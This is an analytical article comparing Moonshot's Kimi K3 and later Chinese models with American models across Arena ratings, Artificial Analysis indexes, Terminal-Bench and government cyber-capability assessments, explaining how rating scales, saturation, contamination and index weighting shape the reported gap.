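K3 was only briefly the best-rated Chinese model. Arena added Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on 2 August, and by the middle of the month Qwen was 8th and K3 12th, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026). K3 ranked above Qwen in Bloomberg's coding chart.

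By November K3 was ahead of Alibaba's models again, but only by 3 points, which is within the margins of error. It ranked 20th overall with 1,487 points, behind 19 American models. The top model, from Google, had 1,526 points, so the gap between the best American and best Chinese models was 39 points, the same as in March.

Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both months, so it can be used to measure how much each side improved. The best Chinese model was 39 points behind it in March, and K3 was 16 points behind it in November, an improvement of 23 points. Opus 4.6 was itself the best American model in March, and by November the best American model was 23 points ahead of it. The two gains are exactly equal partly by luck, since the margin on the leader's score alone was ±10.

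The comparison with Opus 4.6 also limits what we can conclude from K3's text rating. Arena listed Opus 4.6 in February, five months before K3 launched, and K3 still hadn't overtaken it in November after more than 41,000 votes. The 16-point gap is unlikely to be chance, given margins of ±3 and ±4.

K3's rank is much less certain than its rating. Arena gives each model a rank spread, which is the range of places it could hold given the margins of error in its own score and every other model's. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. K3's spread ran from 11th to 32nd because so many models had nearly the same score. A model can therefore drop from 11th place to 20th with little change in its rating, and K3's rating rose by 2 points.

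K3 was a clear improvement on Moonshot's earlier models. The best of them had 1,462 points and ranked 31st in June (Arena, 2026). K3 scored about 25 points higher, enough to win 54% of comparisons with that model.

Each ranking has its own scale, so K3's 1,679 in front-end coding and 1,487 in text can't be used to tell whether it is better at building websites or answering questions. Dekoninck and colleagues show that such comparisons are meaningless because the ratings are shift-invariant. Adding 200 points to every text rating would put K3's text rating above its coding rating without changing any prediction.

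### K3 in the agent ranking

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models as agents, which carry out longer jobs with tools such as a command line. It ranks them by net improvement, an estimate of how much the choice of model changes the outcome of users' real sessions, instead of using the rating formula. The evidence includes whether users download the finished files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again.

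K3 joined in late July with a net improvement of 9.75%, the highest of any open-weight model. When the ranking began, Moonshot's earlier K2.6 had −0.6% and the leader, GPT-5.5 on its high setting, had 10.7%. K3's score would have put it second on that first list, but Arena had added Fable 5 and Sol by the time K3 joined, so its rank in July may have been lower.

This result deserves attention because people were using the models for their own work, so a good-looking answer that failed would probably lead to complaints or retries. But the 9.75% is an estimated effect on sessions, so it can't be compared with Stanford's 2.7% or the coding scores.

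### What a vote can and can't measure

An Arena vote records which answer a person preferred for their own request. Fixed benchmarks rarely test whether an explanation is clear or a piece of writing has the right tone. Arena's text ranking may therefore be more useful than Terminal-Bench to a company that wants a pleasant chat assistant.

The same feature makes it a weak measure of how capable the best models are. Any leading model can handle many everyday requests, so votes on those split almost evenly. Suppose 80% of requests are like that, and the stronger model wins 78% of the time on the other 20%. Its overall win rate would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 78%, or 55.6%, the same as Opus 4.6's expected win rate against Dola-Seed. On the hard requests alone, the rating gap would be about 220 points instead of 39.

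The proportions in that example are invented, but Arena has found that difficult prompts distinguish more clearly between models. Its Expert ranking therefore uses only the hardest 5.5% of prompts.

The November text ranking (Arena, 2026) suggests that the effect is large. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released that month, had 1,502 points, one fewer than Opus 4.6, which was nine months older. K3 was 2 points above the best-rated OpenAI model, although Arena had included GPT-6 Astra since September. Voters probably no longer notice much of what the newer models can do, which is a more plausible explanation than that Anthropic had made no progress since February or that Moonshot had overtaken OpenAI.

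Voters can also prefer a wrong answer, because people often ask about things they don't know, and a confident mistake may look as good to them as a correct answer. Stanford HAI warns that preferences may not match correctness and treats Arena as a complement to other tests.

In front-end coding, voters can at least try out the result. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the relevant skills as those needed to make an appealing application that works as the user intended. Appearance counts for a lot, and voters could easily miss badly organized code or a security flaw. K3 can therefore rank first on Arena and still trail Sol on Terminal-Bench, where appearance doesn't affect the score.

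### How much style matters

An answer's length and formatting also affect votes. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated from public Arena votes that differences in length were worth about 41 rating points on average, slightly more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed.

Subtracting those 41 points from Stanford's 39 would be wrong, because Stanford used ratings with Arena's style control switched on. LMSYS (2024), the research group where Arena began, added this correction to the Bradley–Terry calculation. It estimates how much voters favor longer answers, headers and lists, and removes that effect from each model's rating.

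Some effects lie outside those features. Dekoninck and colleagues found that easily readable answers gained about 11 points and formal ones lost about 15. Their data are from 2024 or earlier, and voters' tastes may have changed since, but effects of that size would still matter in a 39-point gap.

More recent rankings suggest that correcting for formatting can move a model 20 places when ratings are this close together. In Arena's uncorrected text ranking from autumn 2026, an open-weight model from Xiaomi is 11th with 1,491 points. In the corrected ranking, the highest-placed open-weight model from Xiaomi is 31st with 1,480. The lists may come from different days, and each score has a margin of ±9, so the 11-point difference is only a rough indication of the correction's effect.

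Arena has also found biases that the style correction missed. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In those votes, people favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added both effects to its calculation.

### The dispute over private testing

A more serious criticism is that a high rating may partly reflect a company's adaptation of its model to Arena. Researchers who submitted Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, noticed that Arena showed it to voters less often than closed models. They then learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model, according to a passage Willison quotes from their 2025 study. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the study also found that access to Arena-style data can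 improve a model's results on Arena-based tests.

A company can raise its published rating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score, even if the versions are all equally good. If it tests ten, each with a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest score will average about 8 points above the true rating, which is a fifth of the gap Stanford reported.

Uneven numbers of votes can also distort the ratings. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research in which Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could appear stronger than it was.

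Arena defends the private tests in its FAQ, arguing that companies always try out many versions before a release and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which one they choose. Only the released version can enter the public ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In July 2025, it began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, which addresses the problem of some models appearing more than others. It has published its ranking code and some of its voting data, and it filters out suspicious votes and prompts that try to reveal a model's identity.

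These changes correct for luck better than for tuning to voters' tastes. New votes will lower a score that was too high by chance, but they won't lower the score of a model that its developer has tuned to please Arena's voters, because the new voters have similar tastes. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them as customers, although that is not evidence that it has favored any of them.

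K3's results fit this distinction. Its front-end rating rose by 3 points in the two weeks after launch, and its text rating rose by 2 between July and November, so a lucky first score can't plausibly explain either rating. The votes can't show how much of K3's front-end lead comes from better programming and how much from Moonshot's skill at designing pages that people like.

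## Composite indexes, and what harder tests did to the gap

Terminal-Bench covers one kind of work, and Arena's voters judge what they can see in an answer. A composite index is broader because it combines several benchmarks into one weighted score. The index that newspapers quoted in August comes from Artificial Analysis, the testing company that probably also supplied Businessweek's coding scores.

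K3 scored 57 points on version 4.1 of this index at its launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Opus 4.8 56. In late October, on version 5, the best open-weight model was K3's stronger successor, yet it was 12 points behind the leader.

### How ten scores become one

The index is a weighted average. If two models differ by *d* points on a test with weight *w*, that test adds *w* × *d* to the gap between their totals. The table shows this calculation for Fable 5 and K3, using the version 4.1 weights from Artificial Analysis and scores mostly from Moonshot AI's model card. K3's Terminal-Bench score is the one in Businessweek's chart.

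| Test | Type of task | Weight | K3 | Fable 5 | Effect on Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work (a rating) | 20% | 1,668 | 1,760 | +0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 16% | 85.0% | 88.0% | +0.5 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support in finance | 14% | 33.4% | 26.8% | −0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 12% | 43.5% | 53.3% | +1.2 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 58.7% | 60.2% | +0.1 |
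| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 6% | 93.5% | 92.6% | −0.1 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% | 74.7% | 70.0% | −0.3 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% | 23.4% | 28.6% | +0.3 |

These eight tests account for a little under 2 of the 3 points. The rest must come mainly from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with the remaining 12% of the weight.

The two largest effects on the gap apart from GDPval-AA's nearly cancel out, because K3 is better at the banking test and Fable 5 is better at Humanity's Last Exam. With the same test results, Fable 5's lead would shrink to about 1 point if Artificial Analysis moved all of the exam's weight to the banking test, and grow to more than 5 points if it moved the banking test's weight to the exam.

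Artificial Analysis also has to choose how to convert GDPval-AA results, which are ratings like Arena's, to a scale from 0 to 100. For a similar test, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. It seems to use the same conversion here, because K3's ten weighted scores then add up to 57.0, its published total. With this conversion, a 100-point lead on GDPval-AA, which means winning 64% of comparisons, adds 1 point to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 2 points.

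### K3's best and worst results

Two of K3's best results at launch did not count toward its 57 points because Artificial Analysis hadn't yet added those tests to the index. K3 came first on one of them, AutomationBench-AA, with 53%. This test has a model do tasks in simulated business software, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. The model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while doing it.

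K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, a set of tasks from business projects with thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis rated it 1,543, between Fable 5 at 1,574 and Sol at 1,501. By the rating formula, Fable 5's work would win about 54% of comparisons with K3's. The judges are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so any bias toward their own companies' style would count against K3.

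On AA-Briefcase, K3's analysis rated about as high as Fable 5's (1,754 against 1,744), but its presentation rated 1,471, well below Sol's 1,660 and slightly below Opus 4.8's. K3's skill at making web pages that Arena's voters like apparently doesn't extend to business documents. K3 was also slow and expensive. It averaged $10.57 and 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

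On AA-Omniscience, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. The rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. K3 had fewer such questions, so the increase works out to only slightly more wrong answers overall, 28% of all questions compared with 26% for K2.6. K3 also declined to answer much less often.

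The 28% matters to anyone who relies on K3 for facts, but it barely affects the index because avoiding hallucinations had a weight of only 4%. A model that knew as much as K3 but never guessed wrong would have scored 2 points higher.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6%

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. The Next Web links the change to LiveBench, a benchmark that averages scores from several categories and regularly replaces its questions. Two Chinese models were in LiveBench's global ranking in June, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top in agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work through a programming job.

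The Next Web's article doesn't include the formula for the 6% gap. The analysts probably divided the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores by the American score. In that case, if the American model scored 80 points, the Chinese model would have scored 75.2, or 4.8 points less. But 6% could also mean six points, and it could come from the overall average or from selected categories.

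The June figure predates K3, but readers understandably connected the two, because a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst mentioned K3 in the same report as a sign that Z.ai's success was not a one-off.

The Artificial Analysis index gives a rough check on Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% gap. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, which is 15% below Fable 5's 60 and 9% below Opus 4.8's 56. Either US model is a defensible baseline for June, because Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that month. Both gaps exceed 6%, so Bloomberg Intelligence's choice of benchmark made the Chinese models look somewhat closer than this index did.

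The index does support the direction of the change. In mid-June the best open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 44. GLM-5.2 raised that to 51 within weeks, and K3 to 57 in July. The best evidence for the August claim is that Fable 5's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 16 points to 3 in a month, on the same version of the index.

### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score near the maximum, so that it hardly separates them. A simple formula for a model's chance of solving a task shows why this shrinks gaps:

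chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(skill − difficulty)))

Two models whose skill differs by 1 would succeed 62% and 38% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty, a gap of 24 percentage points. On easy tasks they would succeed 95% and 88% of the time, a gap of only 7 points, even though the difference in skill is the same.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 had reached that stage by the time K3 came out. The top five models on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard are within 3 points of each other, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on the test. In Artificial Analysis' results, *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.1 holds the first two places at two different effort settings.

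Such a test can greatly understate the gap between two models. On Vals AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 1.5 points ahead of the company's older Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has harder tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%, a gap of 19.2 points.

The effect is just as large between an American and a Chinese model. In Moonshot's table for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol scored 88.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%, a gap of 6.1 points. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the version between 2.1 and 4.0, Sol scored 34.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 5.1%, a gap of 29 points. Each model ran in the same harness on both tests (Codex for Sol and Claude Code for GLM-5.2). However, OpenAI and Z.ai supplied the scores on the older test themselves, which weakens the comparison.

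Sol scored 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in an independent test that used a common harness. K3's score has to be estimated from its total of 44 on version 4.3 of the index, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0. If K3's scores on the unchanged tests stayed near their July levels, its scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, add up to about 43%. Sol scored 31% on GDP.pdf and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 11%. If K3 scored somewhere between them, it solved between 12% and 32% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. That would put Sol ahead by 8 to 28 points, compared with half a point in Moonshot's table for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the harnesses differed.

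A low score doesn't always mean that a test is hard, because some tasks fail good work through mistakes in their instructions or checks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found such defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Version 2.1 includes the paper's corrections, which raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 tested systems almost unchanged. Terminal-Bench 4.0 corrects another 19 tasks and allows eight hours per task, so that slow models rarely run out of time. It also drops two tasks because every current model solved them in all five attempts. The larger gaps on the newer versions are therefore unlikely to come mainly from faulty tasks.

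### When a test is too hard

The formula also gives small gaps on very hard tasks, where the same two models would succeed 12% and 5% of the time, again only 7 points apart. When nearly all models score close to zero, a weak model can appear to have caught up.

Surge AI's *Benchmarks* includes several tests of this kind. On DAYJOB: Healthcare, which covers clinical and administrative work, Sol scores 4.4% and K3 4.0%. Scores on this test rise in steps of 0.4 points, so the difference is probably a single attempt. Both models failed about 96% of the time, and the test doesn't measure how badly, so the close scores don't show that the two are equally good at healthcare work. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer American model, scores 48.3%.

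K3 scores 0% on DAYJOB: Tax, and the best model scores 10.8%. An attempt counts only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, so K3 may have done most of each assignment correctly or almost none of it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and the French model Mistral Large 4 also score 0%, so the test can't rank the three.

When scores are this low, ratios are more informative than point differences, as they were for failure rates when scores were near the top. On DAYJOB: Finance, Sol scores 11.8% and K3 scores 5.5%. The 6.3-point gap is not much larger than the one in Businessweek's chart, but Sol completed the work more than twice as often.

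### K3 on later versions of the index

Artificial Analysis began replacing saturated tests before K3 existed. In June it dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models all did well on it. It then made several changes between August and October:

- **Version 4.1.1, August.** New AI graders and an updated banking test.
- **Version 4.2, September.** AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf join the index, GPQA Diamond leaves it, and the banking test's weight falls from 14% to 5%.
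- **Version 4.3, September.** AutomationBench-AA replaces the banking test, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces 2.1.
- **Version 5, October.** Three new tests enter, and the company revises or removes several others.

The August update probably explains why Sing Tao Daily reported scores of 60 for K3 and 62 for Fable 5. According to Artificial Analysis, most models moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7. K3's increase from 57 to 60 is consistent with that maximum because, with rounding, the actual increase could have been as small as 2 points. Fable 5's lead over K3 fell from 3 points to 2 with the update, although Moonshot and Anthropic hadn't changed either model.

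On version 4.3 the lead was larger. Fable 5 had 50 points, Sol had 47 and K3 had 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. K3 was now 6 points behind Fable 5 instead of 3, and 3 behind Sol instead of 2. Everyone's total fell because the tests were harder, so K3's drop from 57 to 44 doesn't mean that it got worse. (With version 5 the company also launched a Progress Index to follow models over time on one scale, which is the purpose of Epoch AI's index as well.)

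K3 lost ground even though the index had added AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, two of K3's best tests. One reason is that the index had dropped the banking test, which had helped K3 by almost a point against Fable 5. The harder version of Terminal-Bench probably hurt K3 more.

New American models added to the distance. By September Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points, 9 more than K3.

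K3's price advantage over Sol had also disappeared at the highest settings. At launch, K3 cost $0.94 per index task and Sol cost $1.04, but on version 4.3 K3 cost $2.00 and Sol cost $1.99. At its second-highest effort setting, Sol matched K3's 44 points for $1.18.

### From 3 points to 12

Version 5 appeared on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had widened to 12 points, from 3 on version 4.3.

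The gap appears to have widened because the index changed, not because open-weight models fell behind over time. K3 was 9 points behind in September, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, three days before the new version of the index. The 3-point gap on version 4.3 is therefore almost certainly K3.1 Pro's. If so, the same model went from 3 points behind to 12 within days.

The published scores show where the 12 points come from. In the table below, the scores for AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf are from Moonshot's own comparison, as printed in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The others are from Artificial Analysis.

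| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Effect on Opus 5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | +3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (new) | 10% | 68% | 37% | +3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least +2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | +1.6 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 1,803 | 1,678 | +0.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 69.5% | 73.3% | −0.2 |
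| GDP.pdf | 5% | 30.6% | 34.6% | −0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | at most 64% | 67% | −0.3 or lower |

The three new tests account for at least 9.6 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science contains scientific research tasks done at the command line, HLE-Diamond is a corrected selection from Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes. Opus 5.5 leads by about 24 points on average on these three. Its weighted average lead is less than 1 point on the four tests at the bottom of the table, which Artificial Analysis kept from version 4.3.

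The gap could not have widened to 12 points without the new tests. On AA-Briefcase, K3.1 Pro's weakest of the four older tests, it trails by only about 6 points after conversion, so no reweighting of those four could produce that gap. Artificial Analysis still decided how much the new tests count, and with half the weight on them the gap would be several points smaller.

### Leaked answers or narrower skills

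If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, its score partly measures memory. Contamination can happen by accident, since public benchmarks end up on many websites, or deliberately, because a company wants a good score. Artificial Analysis has been moving to private tests to prevent it. Tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 40% of version 4.2, 45% of version 4.3 and 60% of version 5.

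The open-weight gap grew as private tests became a larger share of the index, but the individual results fit poorly with contamination as the cause. If leaked answers had been raising K3.1 Pro's scores, the gap should be larger on the private tests. Instead, averaged by weight, Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by about 16 points on the public tests in version 5 and by about 11 on the private ones with available scores. (The second figure would be somewhat higher if K3.1 Pro scored well below 28% on FrontierCode.) The two tests with the widest gaps, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, are also both public.

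K3's results point the same way. Moonshot ran K3 on 600 public AutomationBench tasks, where it scored 30.8%, compared with 29.7% for Sol and 29.1% for Fable 5. K3 also came first when Artificial Analysis tested it on 657 tasks that Zapier, the company behind the benchmark, keeps private. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because only Artificial Analysis gives partial credit. On AA-Briefcase, which is also private, K3 did better than on the index as a whole. The Terminal-Bench team looked for public solutions to its 74 tasks and removed only two tasks because of them, which could have changed a score by less than 3 points.

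The results on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to dismiss. According to Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro scores 51.1% on the full version but only 39.4% on HLE-Diamond. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash falls from 42.6% to 21.6%, while Opus 5.5 stays about level and GPT-6 Astra rises from 53.6% to 65.8%. A model that had memorized the original answers, including the wrong ones, would lose points on a version that corrected the errors.

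There is also an innocent explanation. Half of the questions in HLE-Diamond test knowledge, and even the best American models do worse on those than on the reasoning questions. Models that know fewer obscure facts would do badly on such a selection even if they had never seen any answers. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. American companies could also have trained on the original exam, so such training would affect the gap only if one side did more of it than the other.

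Narrower skills explain more of the pattern. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it completes. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists coding, 3D creation, financial research and long-running agent tasks as the focus. Even without leaked test answers, this kind of training can make a model very good at the types of task it practiced, with less improvement elsewhere.

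In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on two coding tests, DeepSWE (75.5 to 74.2) and SWE-Marathon (51.7 to 46.3). On ProgramBench it scores 31.5 to Opus 5.5's 65.0. On Surge AI's sudo L7, which tests engineering judgment on unfamiliar software systems, it scores 16.7%, while the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 50.6%. All four tests involve programming, so a general lack of coding practice doesn't explain K3.1 Pro's low scores on the last two.

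The results in finance are similar. K3.1 Pro scores 17% on DAYJOB: Finance, three times K3's score, so the extra training may have helped. Opus 5.5 scores 42.5%.

Some American models are uneven too. Fable 5.1, which shared the lead on version 4.3, scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 40.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science in Moonshot's table. K3.1 Pro scores almost the same on the science test, at 38.1%, and trails Opus 5.5 and Astra there by 25 points or more. The two newest leaders are therefore well ahead of an American model as well as a Chinese one on that test.

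### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0

K3.1 Pro is also the main reason to doubt that Chinese models do badly on hard tests in general. In late November it was still first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Sol, the best coding model in Businessweek's chart, had solved less than 40% of the same test.

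The lead is small. In 198 attempts, three at each of 66 tasks, K3.1 Pro succeeded 133 times and Gemini 129 times. In Moonshot's own table, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, by 66.4% to 65.7%. A tie for first place is a fair description, and it is a large improvement for Moonshot, whose previous release was far down the same ranking three months earlier.

K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so its progress came from further training and changes to the design. Moonshot could presumably make similar gains on other hard tests, including the new ones in version 5, once it trains for that kind of work. It is less clear whether the gains would carry over to tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark, because K3.1 Pro's skills have grown so unevenly.

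Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when version 5 of the index appeared, so Artificial Analysis gave a second figure for models that people could download. The best of those, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 32 points, 26 behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot published the weights nine days later, on 5 November, which reduced the gap by that definition to 12 points.

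The 12-point gap also depends on which American company is compared. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on version 5. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, only 4 points more than K3.1 Pro.

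## The gap measured in months

Many of the July reports on K3 gave the gap in units of time, which mean the same thing on every test, unlike rating points or index points. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". In the spring, a US government agency had put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind. Estimates for K3 run from 1.2 months to about six, partly because people use "lag" to mean two different things.

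### Looking back and looking forward

The backward lag is the time since a US model first reached the Chinese model's score. The forward lag is the time until a Chinese model matches the current best US model. scaling01 draws this distinction and notes that people usually mean the backward lag, because the forward lag requires a forecast.

Suppose American models reach 50 points on some test in January and 60 in June, and a Chinese model reaches 50 in July. The backward lag is six months. Nobody can know the forward lag in July, because it depends on when a Chinese model reaches 60. If that happens the following February, the forward lag will be eight months.

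Forecasts of the forward lag vary a lot even when they use the same data. scaling01 estimated when China would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The trend for all Chinese models gave a date of 7 March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months. Moonshot's trend gave 23 December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months.

### K3's 37 days on the Artificial Analysis index

In July K3 had 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5 had 60. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 37 days before K3. If no earlier US model had reached 57, the backward lag was 1.2 months.

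None had. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Fable 5 led the index by four points until the July launches, so the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. The check has to use a single version of the index because Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the version in use when it launched. Its score of 60 is from version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced a week later.

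The 37-day figure depends on a one-point difference, though. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, so if it had scored 57 instead of 56, the lag would have been 49 days. Artificial Analysis called K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If a comparable model counts as a match, the lag runs from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April and is 84 days, or 2.8 months. scaling01 got a similar figure, 2.9 months, by fitting a smooth curve to each country's scores and measuring the distance between the curves.

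K3 had still not matched Fable 5's score of 60. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, probably matched Fable 5 when it launched on 24 October. It was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the index. The leader had at least 53, so K3.1 Pro had at least 50, which was Fable 5's score on that version. Unless another Chinese model matched Fable 5 earlier, the forward lag from Fable 5 was 137 days, or 4.5 months, nearly four times the backward lag on K3's launch day.

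### The UK study of hacking skills

The figure of four to seven months, which many newspapers repeated that summer, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones only on cybersecurity. The two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were Chinese, and AISI matched them with American closed models.

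The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight called for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Those two models came out on 5 February and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 4.3 months. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

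The second part used simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without help. In one of them, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The upper end of "four to seven months" comes from that comparison.

V4-Pro did worse than the range suggests on The Last Ones, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work even when it was new. Its lag on this test was therefore more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model can get stuck through poor long-term planning as well as a lack of hacking skill.

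AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns that the narrowing may not continue, because in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in its records. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps.

AISI also says that its results don't support conclusions about other skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) limited its claim to a narrower gap "in cyber capabilities". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented four to seven months as the gap between Chinese and American models in general. It then discussed K3, which AISI had not yet tested.

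### Government tests of K3

AISI tested K3 soon afterwards with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were released, and they updated it on 12 August. It finds K3's cyber capabilities stronger than GLM-5.2's but well behind those of the leading American models.

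On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had finished it before, and the best of those succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts.

The other test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so customers would not get the same results from the public versions.

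The assessment does not give the lag in months, and it covers less than CAISI's earlier work. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, software development, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, and found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also rated the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2. K3's rating covers only cyber skills and is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings.

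Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a private test of long cyberattacks, at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and K3 has now solved some too. That suggests K3 was roughly four to six months behind in solving any scenario at all, but by July the American models may have been solving many more than K3.

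### How Epoch AI puts many tests on one scale

The broadest estimate for K3 comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index uses the formula that explains why easy tests shrink gaps, with an added slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Its slope is how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's software looks for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the published scores at once. Two models can be compared even if one took only an easy benchmark and the other took only a hard one, because the scores of models that took both place the two benchmarks on the same scale.

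This handles saturation better than a weighted average does. K3's capability score is 157.33 and Fable 5's is 162.48, a gap of about 5 points. On an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that gap produces these scores:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | K3 | Fable 5 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 97% | 99% | 2 |
| 150 | 81% | 92% | 11 |
| 160 | 37% | 62% | 25 |

A weighted average would treat the 2-point gap as a near tie. Epoch AI's method can assign all three gaps the same difference in capability, if its difficulty estimates are correct.

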